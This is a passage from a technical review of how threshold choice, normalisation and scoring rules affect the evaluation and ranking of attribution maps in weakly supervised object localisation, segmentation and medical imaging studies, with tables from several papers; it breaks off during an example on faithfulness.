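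The threshold explains only part of the contrast with the published results, because the re-evaluation changed several things at once. The new scores don't depend on whether the classifier names the right category. HaS and ACoL improved classification accuracy by 2.8 and 2.3 points on average, which raises top-1 localisation even if the maps are no better. CAM also gained from tuning. With InceptionV3 on ImageNet, the re-tuned CAM reached 48.8% top-1 localisation, about the same as the 48.7% that ADL's inventors had reported for that network. Choe and colleagues list thresholds, the classification requirement, unequal supervision and different training budgets as causes, but don't measure how much each contributed.

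The choice of score still matters after tuning. In their own runs on CUB, CAM averages 68.8% on the older MaxBoxAcc, HaS 70.7% and ADL 70.8%, but HaS and ADL both score below CAM on PxAP. Their statement that no method improved on CAM for birds is therefore true for PxAP but not for MaxBoxAcc, which counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

The extended study also tested four gradient-based attribution methods on OpenImages. Plain gradients had a PxAP of 54.8%, guided backprop 54.2% and Integrated Gradients 57.5%, compared with 60.5% for CAM. SmoothGrad scored lower than a blob in the centre of the frame, which got 46.7%. The best result for Integrated Gradients with any network, 58.6%, was just below CAM's worst, 58.7%. But Choe and colleagues blurred the gradient maps heavily before scoring them, because blurring had helped on the tuning images. The comparison therefore measures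 how well the blurred maps locate objects, and the original grainy maps would have scored lower.

### Normalisation changes the order

A tuned threshold can't correct for the way min-max normalisation shifts the background score from image to image. Activation maps often contain negative values, and the lowest value differs between images. Suppose the background has a raw score of 0 and the strongest pixel 0.4. If the lowest pixel is −0.1, normalisation puts the background at 0.2. If a single pixel is −0.4, the background rises to 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 then excludes the background in the first image but keeps almost the whole picture in the second.

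Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found this pattern in real maps. For HaS with the VGG network on CUB, almost every image whose lowest raw value was below −0.07 ended up with a wrong box. They compared min-max normalisation with division by the maximum and with two rules based on percentiles. PaS, from an earlier paper, subtracts the minimum and divides by the 90th percentile, so that a few very strong pixels don't shrink the rest. Their own rule, IVR, subtracts a low or middle percentile instead of the minimum:

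$$s'_i = \frac{s_i - P_p(s)}{\max_k s_k - P_p(s)},$$

where $P_p(s)$ is the $p$-th percentile of the map. All four rules were followed by a search for the best threshold. The table gives MaxBoxAccV2 on CUB, averaged over the three networks.

| Method | Min-max | Maximum | PaS | IVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 61.1 | 62.4 | 60.2 | 64.3 |
| HaS | 60.6 | 65.4 | 58.1 | 67.9 |
| ACoL | 60.0 | 59.7 | 59.9 | 61.8 |
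| SPG | 57.5 | 59.2 | 56.2 | 61.7 |
| ADL | 61.1 | 63.4 | 59.7 | 63.9 |
| CutMix | 60.8 | 64.1 | 59.9 | 66.8 |

HaS is half a point behind CAM with min-max normalisation and 3.6 points ahead with IVR. It ranks fourth under min-max, fifth under PaS and first under the other two normalisations. Changing the normalisation can thus change which method ranks first, even when researchers tune the threshold separately for each method.

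These differences also show how much a single threshold lowers the scores. Each of the four rules subtracts one number from every pixel of an image and divides by another. This leaves the order of the pixels unchanged, so the same boxes are available for that image under every rule. The scores differ only because one threshold has to serve all the images. Using the best threshold for each image would therefore score at least as high as the best column in the table, which means at least 7.3 points above the min-max score for HaS and at least 3.2 points above it for CAM. Little of this gain can come from lucky per-image choices, since IVR still uses one threshold for the whole test set.

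IVR needs one more setting, the percentile, which Kim and colleagues chose for CAM on the tuning images and then applied to every method. The best percentile on CUB was the 45th for VGG and the 60th for the other two networks. On ImageNet, the best values were between the 25th and the 35th. Setting the classifier's negative weights to zero, another remedy for very low values, left IVR less to correct, and its lead over min-max normalisation for HaS on CUB was then only 2.0 points.

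The effect was smaller on the other data sets. On ImageNet, ADL moved from fifth place under min-max to first under IVR, but only 0.6 points separated the top five methods. On OpenImages, dividing by the maximum worked best for five of the six methods, and CAM stayed in first place. Kim and colleagues link this to how much the maps' minimum values vary. With VGG, the spread of the maximum values was about 11 times that of the minimum values on CUB and about 18 times on OpenImages, so the minimum values affected the normalised maps less on OpenImages.

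They conclude that all the later methods improve on CAM for birds, contrary to the 2020 study, but in their figures only HaS and CutMix beat CAM under IVR. Choe and colleagues found a similar result in their extended study. When they divided by the maximum instead of using min-max normalisation, HaS went from 1.9 points below CAM to 0.5 above it on CUB, and CutMix went from 1.0 below to 1.1 above. Averaged over all three data sets, CutMix then led CAM by 0.2 points. Choe and colleagues treat this as confirming that no later method had improved much on CAM. The differences are small enough to support that conclusion, but the order of the methods did change.

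### One threshold or one per image

Weakly supervised segmentation starts from the same maps but needs pixel masks instead of boxes. Researchers threshold a classifier's activation maps and train a segmentation network on the resulting rough masks, so errors in the threshold carry over into the network.

Lee, Kim and Shim (2022), in *Threshold Matters in WSSS*, argue that the main cause of poor masks is the single global threshold, rather than CAM's narrow focus, which most papers in this field blame. They used the true masks of the PASCAL VOC 2012 training images to find the best threshold for each image, and compared these with the usual global value of 0.15. The best thresholds varied widely, even among photographs of dogs, and many were far from 0.15. At the global threshold, some masks covered too little of the object, but others extended far into the background, which a narrow focus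 can't explain.

They trace the problem to how the classifier computes its score. CAM networks average the activation map over all positions, so very different maps can give the same score. They illustrate the consequence with an example of ten positions, four of them on the object.

| | Object positions | Background positions | Average | Thresholds that recover the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
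| Peaked map | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0 (six times) | 1.0 | above 0 and up to 0.14 |
| Spread-out map | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.33 (six times) | 1.0 | above 0.17 and up to 1 |

Each map is divided by its maximum before thresholding. Training on the classification score does not favor either map. No single threshold recovers both objects, and a threshold of 0.15 fails on both, with an IoU of 0.25 for the peaked map and 0.40 for the spread-out one. The best single threshold gives an average IoU of 0.70, while a separate threshold for each map gives 1.00.

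Lee and colleagues show the best thresholds as a histogram, but in their main paper they do not report how much per-image thresholds would raise IoU. The lower bounds from the normalisation study, 3.2 points for CAM and 7.3 for HaS, are for boxes on bird photographs and may not hold for masks of everyday objects.

Choosing a threshold for each image would require the true masks, which are not available in this task, so AMN changes the maps instead. AMN is a network that learns to label each pixel as object or background, with cleaned-up CAM masks as its training targets. This pushes the values towards 0 and 1, so that a wide range of thresholds gives similar masks. For CAM and for RIB, a stronger rival, small changes in the threshold sharply changed the mean IoU over all categories. AMN's mean IoU was higher and varied less with the threshold.

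AMN's largest gains over RIB came in categories where a global threshold works badly. Dining tables usually produce one very strong peak, so their best threshold is far below the global one. AMN's masks for this category had an IoU of 62.8%, compared with 41.9% for RIB's. For televisions, where the best threshold varies a lot from picture to picture, AMN scored 63.1% and RIB 54.2%. Over all categories, AMN's lead was smaller, 72.2% against 70.6%.

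These gains reflect more than the effect of the threshold. AMN has an extra round of training, and it receives the picture's true labels as an input, so it can't confuse a cow with a horse unless both are present. Using the labels accounts for 3.1 of the 5.9 points by which AMN beats masks made from CAM with the same final refinement. The other 2.8 points come from the pixel-by-pixel training, which changes the shape of the maps as well as their contrast.

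### Do test boxes give too much help?

MaxBoxAcc sets its threshold using the bounding boxes of the test images, although the task is to find objects without boxes. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, object that nobody could set a threshold this way in practice, so the reported accuracy is too high. They also object to the tuning images, because for ImageNet, Choe and colleagues drew boxes on 10,000 photographs just to choose settings.

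Choe and colleagues found that a simple network trained directly on the tuning images and their boxes averaged 72.3% over the three data sets, compared with 64.5% for CAM. On CUB the difference was 14.2 points. A user who has such boxes would do better to train on them than to tune a threshold with them.

They defend the use of some boxes or masks as unavoidable, because a network can't learn from image labels alone that water isn't part of a duck. Every earlier method, they argue, had therefore relied on location labels somewhere, often by checking results on the test set. They preferred to give every method the same fixed amount of location information. They also suggest adding pictures of water without ducks to the training data. Water would then be a weaker sign of "duck", and a threshold could separate the bird from the lake more easily.

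Some papers' results depend even more on the evaluation images. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduce SCM in *Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration*. They measured box accuracy after every round of training and kept the version of the network that scored best on the images they used for evaluation. This choice matters because, in their own analysis, the network located birds best fairly early in training, while later versions classified better but highlighted only part of the bird.

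### What happens without the test boxes

Murtaza and colleagues measured the effect on eight methods from 2016 to 2023, with at least 180 settings for each. They varied two choices separately: which boxes guide the selection of the trained model, and which boxes set the threshold. Besides the true boxes, they made substitutes for the validation images in three ways:

- Selective search merges similar neighbouring patches into candidate regions and needs no training.
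- A region proposal network (RPN) has learned from boxes in other data sets to find objects of any kind.
- CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, produces an activation map for the category name, and Otsu's method turns it into a box.

Selective search and the RPN propose many boxes per picture. Murtaza and colleagues narrowed these down with the proposals' own scores, kept those that contained the highest point of a CAM, and used a classifier to choose among those left. On CUB, the average IoU of the resulting boxes with the true boxes was 71.2% for the RPN, 68.8% for CLIP and only 40.0% for selective search.

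The table gives CAM's MaxBoxAcc on the CUB test images. The researchers chose CAM's settings by test accuracy in both columns, so the columns are meant to differ only in the source of the threshold.

| Boxes for the validation images | Threshold from true test boxes | Threshold from validation boxes |
|---|---|---|
| True boxes | 70.40 | 69.50 |
| RPN | 71.10 | 70.43 |
| CLIP | 70.62 | 69.88 |
| Selective search | 69.89 | 27.97 |

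With true boxes, CAM scores 0.90 points lower on the bird photographs when the threshold is chosen on the validation images instead of the test images. Five other methods lose between 0.4 and 1.2 points. These losses are small compared with the 20-point lead of the transformer-based methods, but larger than several of the differences between CAM and its successors in the 2020 study. Part of the loss may come from differences between the photographs rather than from the advantage of tuning on the test images, since the validation pictures of birds come from a separate collection. On ImageNet, CAM loses 0.16 points and some other methods gain slightly. For the same model, no threshold can score higher on the test images than the one tuned on them, so where a method gains, the two columns must compare different trained models.

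The drop to 27.97% with selective search has a different cause, probably the poor quality of the boxes, though Murtaza and colleagues don't explain it. In the left column, selective search only helps to choose among trained models, and the true test boxes still set the threshold. Choosing a model requires only that better models tend to score higher, which can hold even if the boxes are inaccurate. But the threshold determines the size of every predicted box. If the validation boxes are systematically too large or too small, the threshold that fits them best reproduces that error on the test images.

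Requiring an IoU of 0.5 makes the damage worse. Suppose a bird's true box covers 30% of the picture, and the substitute box lies inside it and covers 12%, so their IoU is 0.40. A threshold that reproduces the substitute box exactly would then count as a failure, just as if it had missed the bird. On ImageNet, where the selective-search boxes were somewhat better (an average IoU of 45.1%), CAM's accuracy fell less, from 63.60% to 46.97%.

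The choice of threshold also changes the ranking of the methods. The next table compares models that Murtaza and colleagues selected by classification accuracy alone. They report accuracy at the best test threshold and with Otsu's method, which computes a threshold from each map, but they don't state that both figures for a method come from the same trained model. NL-CCAM combines the maps of several categories, and TS-CAM, SCM and SAT use transformers.

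| Method | Selective search, test threshold | Selective search, validation threshold | Class labels, test threshold | Class labels, Otsu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 69.89 | 27.97 | 66.98 | 32.99 |
| HaS | 74.73 | 25.42 | 67.62 | 37.00 |
| ACoL | 74.14 | 33.43 | 66.62 | 46.59 |
| ADL | 74.99 | 27.39 | 67.82 | 40.97 |
| NL-CCAM | 45.97 | 31.89 | 64.15 | 52.67 |
| TS-CAM | 88.71 | 29.49 | 88.36 | 51.77 |
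| SCM | 91.76 | 26.44 | 88.47 | 30.82 |
| SAT | 92.23 | 41.62 | 79.70 | 69.60 |

SCM falls from second place to seventh when the threshold comes from the selective-search boxes. Among the models selected by class labels, it has the highest accuracy at the best test threshold and the lowest with Otsu's method. NL-CCAM instead rises from last place to second. For most methods, far more of the loss comes from the choice of threshold than from selecting the model without true boxes. CAM, for example, loses 3.4 points when class labels replace true boxes in selecting the model, and another 34.0 points when Otsu's method replaces the best threshold.

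Otsu's method worked well on the CLIP maps for the CUB validation images, with an average IoU of 68.8%, compared with 69.6% for the best of 1,000 thresholds. A rule that needs no boxes can therefore be nearly optimal for one explanation method and halve another's accuracy. Comparisons that apply Otsu's method to every map can be biased in the same way.

### Where the protocol stands

Murtaza and colleagues recommend using substitute boxes on the validation images to select the model and set the threshold. For CAM on CUB, this gives 68.93% with the RPN and 67.98% with CLIP, compared with 69.20% for true validation boxes. But the RPN was trained on boxes people drew for other data sets, so it still depends on human location labels. Selective search, the only one of the three box sources that needs no training, gives 22.79%. The recommendation works if someone has already trained a good object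 finder, which may not be true for unusual objects.

They also advise against relying only on the share of boxes above a required overlap. SAT's MaxBoxAcc of 92.14% on CUB suggests that the data set is almost solved, but SAT's average IoU there is 73.67%.

These recommendations are not yet standard practice. In a 2026 comparison of explanation methods on artworks, for instance, Schneider still picks the best threshold for each method on the test images. In segmentation, *Rethinking Saliency-Guided Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2024) again found that the choice of threshold matters and had received little attention, and it offers a common framework with shared maps for seven methods. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level and Spatial-Level Activation Expansion for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, still start from the older diagnosis that activation maps cover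 too little of the object.

Whether it is acceptable to tune a threshold on the test images depends on the purpose of the comparison. Using the best threshold is reasonable for testing whether a map contains enough information to outline the object, and with thousands of test images it inflates the score only slightly. A score meant to show what a user without bounding boxes would get must use the rule that user would apply to set the threshold. SCM ranks first by one of these standards and last by the other.

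## Comparisons with expert outlines in medical images

Medical images are a harder test for attribution maps than photographs of birds because the target is often small, its edges are blurred, and the specialists who provide the masks don't always agree. Researchers comparing explanation methods on skin lesions, chest X-rays and brain scans have reached different conclusions about how much the threshold matters.

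### Skin lesions at three thresholds

*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, by Serra Aksoy (2025), tests the choice of threshold most directly. Aksoy trained a ResNet-18 network to tell melanoma from other skin lesions on HAM10000, which has 10,015 close-up skin images, and scored seven attribution methods on 500 test images with lesion masks. Four are forms of Integrated Gradients (IG). Vanilla IG is the plain form, SmoothGrad IG averages over noisy copies of the image, Blur IG starts from a blurred copy instead of a black image, and Guided IG picks a path that avoids noisy gradients. The other three methods are XRAI, Grad-CAM and LIME.

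The table gives AUC-IoU, which covers 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, and the IoU at three single thresholds, averaged over the 500 images. The ranks in brackets are calculated from the published scores and do not appear in the paper.

| Method | AUC-IoU | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.1844 (1) | 0.2784 (1) | 0.2331 (1) | 0.1483 (2) |
| LIME | 0.1409 (2) | 0.1565 (4) | 0.1565 (2) | 0.1565 (1) |
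| SmoothGrad IG | 0.1172 (3) | 0.1980 (2) | 0.1095 (4) | 0.0536 (4) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1146 (4) | 0.1856 (3) | 0.1266 (3) | 0.0671 (3) |
| Blur IG | 0.0979 (5) | 0.1425 (6) | 0.0785 (6) | 0.0467 (5) |
| Guided IG | 0.0968 (6) | 0.1508 (5) | 0.0788 (5) | 0.0412 (6) |
| Vanilla IG | 0.0606 (7) | 0.0904 (7) | 0.0422 (7) | 0.0200 (7) |

LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, while SmoothGrad IG falls from second to fourth at 0.5 and XRAI from first to second at 0.7. LIME's reversals with SmoothGrad IG and Grad-CAM are real. A paper that used only 0.3 would rank both methods above LIME, and one that used only 0.7 would rank both far below it. The swap between LIME and XRAI is less certain, because their gap at 0.7 is 0.008, about one and a half times the standard error of LIME's average alone, and Aksoy doesn't test it.

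Five of the 21 pairs of methods change order between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, and three of those pairs include LIME. The other two are Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad IG and Blur IG with Guided IG. Aksoy found no significant difference in AUC-IoU within either of these pairs, so most of the instability comes from LIME.

LIME's IoU is the same at all three thresholds, which Aksoy attributes to its use of image patches. Patches alone wouldn't produce this, because if they had different weights, some would drop out as the threshold rose and the IoU would change. The constant score suggests that every pixel had a value close to 0 or 1, so LIME's maps were probably binary before Aksoy applied any threshold. Showing only the patches with positive weight, as LIME's inventors recommend, would produce such a map. If so, Aksoy scored LIME with a cut-off that had already been chosen, but scored the other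 six methods at whatever cut-off the comparison used.

The table also shows that LIME could rank fourth at best if each method used its own best threshold. At 0.3, XRAI, SmoothGrad IG and Grad-CAM all score above 0.1565, the only score LIME can reach. AUC-IoU ranks LIME second because the average includes high thresholds, at which the other maps are almost empty.

### The 200-point swing

Aksoy's abstract states that the choice of threshold can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points. The figure doesn't describe a change of rank. It comes from comparing a method's AUC-IoU with the same method's IoU at one threshold:

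$$\text{relative difference} = \frac{\text{AUC-IoU} - \text{IoU}(\tau)}{\text{IoU}(\tau)} \times 100\% .$$

For vanilla IG, this percentage is −33% at a threshold of 0.3 and +203% at 0.7, a swing of about 236 points. No other method has a swing above 171 points. Yet vanilla IG ranks last at all three thresholds and on AUC-IoU. Its percentage at 0.7 is large because the divisor, its IoU at that threshold, is only 0.02. Vanilla IG's IoU falls by 0.07 between the two thresholds, less than that of any other method except LIME. XRAI's IoU falls by 0.13, but its swing is only 58 points.

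LIME's relative difference is −10% at every threshold, which Aksoy treats as a sign that single thresholds are reliable for this method. The difference arises only because AUC-IoU's threshold range is 0.9 wide (0.9 × 0.1565 = 0.1409). Dividing all the areas by 0.9 would remove it without changing any rank.

The significance tests have the same limitation. Aksoy compared AUC-IoU with single-threshold IoU for every method and threshold, and all 133 comparisons were significant. For LIME, a significant result was almost guaranteed, because multiplying every positive score by 0.9 always lowers it. The tests show that an average over thresholds differs from the value at a single threshold, but they don't test whether one method overtakes another.

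AUC-IoU also depends on the contrast of the maps, so it isn't a neutral reference for measuring the bias of single thresholds. Its ranking differs from those at all three single thresholds. It places SmoothGrad IG above Grad-CAM, as at a threshold of 0.3; LIME second, as at 0.5; and Blur IG above Guided IG, as at 0.7. XRAI's first place is the most secure result, since it leads on AUC-IoU and at two of the three thresholds, and its lead over LIME on AUC-IoU is highly significant.

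Two features of the set-up may also have affected the scores. First, the network misclassified roughly 80 of the 500 images, and there is less reason to expect a map to match the lesion when the prediction is wrong. Aksoy included all 167 melanoma images from the test set, and the network found only 60% of the melanomas, so it missed about 67. It recognised 96% of the other lesions, so it made about 13 errors in the remaining 333 images. Second, Grad-CAM used a layer that Aksoy had kept frozen during training, so the layer's grids recorded patterns learned from everyday photographs, and only the gradients reflected the skin task.

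### Small lesions and large ones

Aksoy also split the images by lesion size and found that most methods scored higher on large lesions. Grad-CAM's AUC-IoU rose from 0.046 on small lesions to 0.171 on large ones. But the IoU of an uninformative map also rises with object size, so lesion size alone explains part of this increase.

The published size limits give a rough idea of how large that part is. They are 40,956 and 84,880 pixels in 768 by 768 masks, or 6.9% and 14.4% of the image. The last row of the table gives the AUC-IoU of a map that marks every pixel, which is 0.9 times the lesion's share of the image.

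| Method | Small (133 images) | Medium (160) | Large (207) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.106 | 0.160 | 0.254 |
| LIME | 0.061 | 0.139 | 0.194 |
| SmoothGrad IG | 0.083 | 0.106 | 0.149 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.046 | 0.099 | 0.171 |
| Blur IG | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.096 |
| Guided IG | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.121 |
| Vanilla IG | 0.031 | 0.052 | 0.087 |
| Marking every pixel | at most 0.063 | 0.063 to 0.130 | at least 0.130 |

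The score for marking every pixel at least doubles from the small-lesion group to the large-lesion group. Grad-CAM's score grows by a factor of 3.7, XRAI's by 2.4 and SmoothGrad IG's by 1.8. We can't tell whether Grad-CAM really finds large lesions better without the average lesion size in each group, which Aksoy doesn't report. If small lesions filled 4% of the image on average and large ones 20%, the score for marking every pixel would grow by a factor of 5, more than any of the methods' scores.

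On large lesions, Guided IG, Blur IG and vanilla IG all score below a map that marks every pixel. The same comparison works for the whole test set, where the average lesion fills at least 8.2% of its image, so marking every pixel gives an IoU of at least 0.082 at any threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, only LIME and XRAI score above 0.082. Marking every pixel would also give an AUC-IoU of at least 0.074, compared with 0.061 for vanilla IG. Much of the lower half of Aksoy's ranking therefore orders methods that, on this score, do about as well as no explanation or worse.

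Lesion size changes the ranking about as much as the threshold does. Blur IG is second on small lesions and sixth on large ones, while Grad-CAM moves from sixth to third and LIME from fifth to second. Blur IG tends to produce a compact round spot, which may explain why its score hardly depends on the lesion. Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, so a cell that straddles the edge of a small lesion spreads its value over a lot of healthy skin. Aksoy recommends XRAI for small lesions, but XRAI leads Blur IG there by only 0.010, and its scores on those images have a standard deviation of 0.091.

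### Chest X-rays with a radiologist benchmark

An IoU of 0.2 is hard to judge without knowing what a specialist would score. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on 668 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, and three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings. The second group's agreement with the first was the benchmark for seven attribution methods. The benchmark radiologists did best on enlarged hearts (cardiomegaly), but even there their mean IoU was only 0.72, so no method could be expected to come close to 1.

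They binarised the maps with Otsu's method, then repeated the comparison using the threshold for each finding that gave the highest mean IoU on separate validation X-rays. The two ways of choosing a threshold did not give significantly different results in the comparison with radiologists. On bird photographs, by contrast, replacing the best threshold with Otsu's had halved CAM's accuracy. The type of score may explain some of this difference, because a small change in a region's size barely changes the mean IoU but can push many boxes below a required overlap. The check also compares only one method, Grad-CAM, with people, so it provides little evidence about how the seven methods rank.

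Saporta and colleagues also smoothed the Integrated Gradients maps before measuring IoU, a step Aksoy doesn't mention. They averaged the maps over squares of 50 or 100 pixels a side, depending on the network, and tuned the sizes on the validation images. Smoothing fills the gaps in a grainy map, so a threshold no longer leaves scattered dots. Two studies can therefore apply the same threshold to the same method and still get different scores if only one smooths the maps.

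They also scored the maps by hit rate in the pointing game, which needs no threshold. For comparison, the benchmark radiologists marked the single most representative point of each finding. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 network was generally the best method, but it fell short of the radiologists by 24.0% on mean IoU and by 29.4% on hit rate.

On mean IoU, Grad-CAM did significantly better than the radiologists for two findings, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). For consolidation, its IoU was more than twice theirs. On hit rate, it didn't significantly beat them for any finding, so a study that reported only IoU could have claimed that Grad-CAM localises consolidation better than radiologists do. Radiologists differ over where such patches end, and Grad-CAM's broad regions may overlap more with a generous outline than a cautious human outline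 does. This disagreement doesn't affect hit rate when the point is in the middle of the patch.

Here too, Grad-CAM's IoU was higher for large findings and lower for elongated or irregular ones. It fell furthest below the radiologists' IoU on small and complex findings, and for lung lesions it was 76% lower. Comparing with radiologists accounts for some of the size effect, because small errors at the edge of a small object lower everybody's IoU, but it doesn't remove it completely. Marking the whole image scores higher when the finding is large, and this helps a poor map more than a good outline, so the gap would narrow on large findings even for a map with no information.

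To score all the X-rays, and not just those where the network had correctly detected the finding, they needed a second cut-off. A normalised map always highlights something, so they emptied the map whenever the predicted probability fell below a level tuned on the validation set. Reports of a map's threshold can leave out this probability cut-off, although it determines which images have any detected region.

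Hit rates have become common in newer comparisons on chest X-rays. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on 520 CheXpert findings with a radiologist benchmark. The map's highest pixel lay inside the expert outline for 57.5% of the findings with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The DenseNet's rate was 54.1% over all annotated CheXpert findings and 32.7% on a collection from Vietnam, where the transformer's was 22.4%. Hit rates don't use a threshold, so a badly chosen one can't explain these gaps.

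A single hit rate over all findings can depend on how common each finding is, so it is hard to compare between hospitals whose patients have different diseases. The DenseNet's hit rate for cardiomegaly was 96.4% at the hospital that supplied its training images. The heart is large and sits in nearly the same place on every frontal X-ray, so a method could do well on this finding by always pointing at the same spot.

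*MedicalPatchNet* introduces a patch-based classifier meant to be self-explaining and also uses the hit rate against the outlines that Saporta and colleagues published. The classifier and the conventional network it is compared with have almost the same average area under the ROC curve over the ten findings (0.907 and 0.908), so better classification is unlikely to explain a difference between their maps.

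### Precision-recall area and the average mask

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, avoided choosing a threshold in another way, by computing the area under the precision-recall curve. They preferred this to ROC area because the findings cover few pixels. They tested eight attribution methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and one with boxes around pneumonia.

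Their most useful addition was a baseline that uses neither the image nor the network. They averaged all the masks in the training and validation sets, which gives a map of where the disease usually is, and used that map for every test image.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier masks | 0.142 | 0.465 |
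| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on the outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that beat the average mask on both data sets. On pneumonia, the other seven methods all scored below the average mask. The mask scored 0.465 there using only where pneumonia tends to occur, so XRAI's 0.519 on its own might suggest that it worked better than it did.

The baseline also helps to compare the two diseases. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, warns that precision-recall area depends on how common the positive cases are, which for maps means how much of the image the target fills. XRAI's raw score is more than twice as high on pneumonia as on pneumothorax. But XRAI scores 58% higher than the average mask on pneumothorax and only 12% higher on pneumonia.

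XRAI comes first both here and on the skin lesions, even though precision-recall area depends only on the order of the pixels within an image, while AUC-IoU also depends on contrast. This agreement suggests that the threshold alone doesn't produce XRAI's lead over the forms of Integrated Gradients, but it doesn't establish that XRAI explains the network best. When Arun and colleagues replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, XRAI's maps stayed more similar to the originals than maps of different images were to each other. XRAI derives its regions from the image before ranking them, so much of a map's shape may stay the same regardless of what the network has learned.

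For SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients, the untrained network gave better pneumonia maps than the trained one. The maps from Grad-CAM, guided backprop and their combination, Guided Grad-CAM, changed enough on both data sets when the weights were randomized, but none of the three methods beat the average mask on either. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network on outlines or boxes if the goal is to locate the disease.

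### Brain scans with a known source of signal

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, provide the strongest evidence that rankings can hold when the threshold changes. They used about 45,000 brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study, and gave their networks tasks where they knew the location of the useful information.

A single measurement from a scan is unsuitable for this purpose because a network could estimate it from other regions. The volume of the hippocampus, for example, correlates with brain size and age. Siegel and colleagues therefore removed the part of each measurement that other brain measurements could predict, and trained a network on what was left. To check the result, they blanked out the target region. When the target was the average brightness of the pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, the network explained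 74% of the variation with the full scan and none without the pallidum. This makes the region's outline a much better reference for the explanation than a lesion mask, which shows where the disease is but not what the network used.

They built ten such tasks and two artificial diseases that each combine two regions. They also built a task of estimating the volume of white-matter lesions, for which they had lesion masks, and compared explanations of predicted age with the brain regions known to change with age. Their main score was relevance mass accuracy, the share of a map's total relevance that lies inside the target.

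Before scoring, the researchers took absolute values, smoothed the maps and set values below a chosen percentile of each map to zero. They tested no threshold and thresholds at the 80th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles. The 99th gave the highest score in nearly all cases, so they made it the default. When they instead used the best threshold for each combination of method and task, the scores hardly changed and the ranking of the methods remained consistent. A parallel test on ImageNet photographs, with the 95th percentile as the default, gave the same result.

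This is good evidence that tuning the threshold separately for each method added little in their experiment, but weaker evidence that the threshold doesn't matter. The default was already the best choice in nearly all cases, so most of the comparison is between identical thresholds. The ranking of methods could still be different at the 80th percentile or without a threshold.

The type of threshold helps explain why Siegel and colleagues found more stable rankings than Aksoy. A percentile cut keeps the same number of voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels) from every map, whether a method's values are mostly low or mostly high. Aksoy's thresholds apply to the values themselves, so a threshold of 0.7 leaves some maps almost empty.

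Unlike IoU, mass accuracy also doesn't penalise a map for missing part of the target. Raising the cut removes the weaker voxels, which improves the score for every method if the strongest voxels lie on the target. The same high cut can then be best for all methods. IoU falls when a high cut removes parts of the target, and the best compromise differs from method to method.

Maps A and B from the earlier ten-pixel example show the combined effect. Map A ranks every object pixel above the background, but most of its object pixels are faint. Map B is bright on the object but ranks one background pixel too high. At a value threshold of 0.5, B has the higher IoU, 0.80 to A's 0.25. With a percentile threshold and mass accuracy, B never scores higher than A, however many pixels are kept. Mass accuracy is 1.00 for A and 0.82 for B when the top four pixels are kept, and 0.76 and 0.75 when all ten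 are.

The differences between methods were also larger on the brain scans. In eight of the single-region tasks, SmoothGrad ranked the target among the top three regions in at least 99% of cases. Grad-CAM did so in 84% of cases for the volume of the caudate, another deep structure, but in 6% for the hippocampus and in none for the brightness of the putamen. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) often highlighted areas far from the target. For the thickness of one small fold of the cortex, it did so in 86% to 99% of cases, depending on the version of LRP, compared with 4% for SmoothGrad. These figures are based on comparisons of values within a single map, so changing the map's contrast would not affect them.

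Other choices had a much larger effect than the threshold. When Siegel and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to an earlier group of layers, its success rate rose from 6% to 65% for the hippocampus but fell from 84% to 8% for the caudate. The ranking of methods reversed on ImageNet photographs, where LRP and Grad-CAM did well and SmoothGrad was comparatively weak. Siegel and colleagues suggest that LRP and Grad-CAM suit large objects with sharp edges, which brain scans mostly lack.

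SmoothGrad did well on brain scans, but in the chest X-ray tests of Arun and colleagues it scored significantly below the average mask on pneumothorax. The two studies used different networks, tasks and scores, and less was known about what the chest X-ray networks relied on. Siegel and colleagues had checked that the signal came from the outlined region. A network that detects pneumothorax may use only part of the outlined area, or something outside it, and an accurate map would then score poorly at any threshold.

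## Whether finding the object measures the explanation

Researchers compute a localisation score from an attribution map and a mask, without using the model. A map that outlines a cat gets the same score whether the model relied on the cat or on the sofa under it. The score may therefore not measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model used.

Suppose a cat fills four pixels of a ten-pixel picture, and a litter box fills two others. Each map below gives some pixels a 1 and the rest a 0.

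| Pixels marked | Model for which the map is correct | Detection score | Best IoU | Mass accuracy | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litter box | Uses only the litter box | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Cat's head (one pixel) | Uses only the head | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Whole cat | Uses the whole cat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

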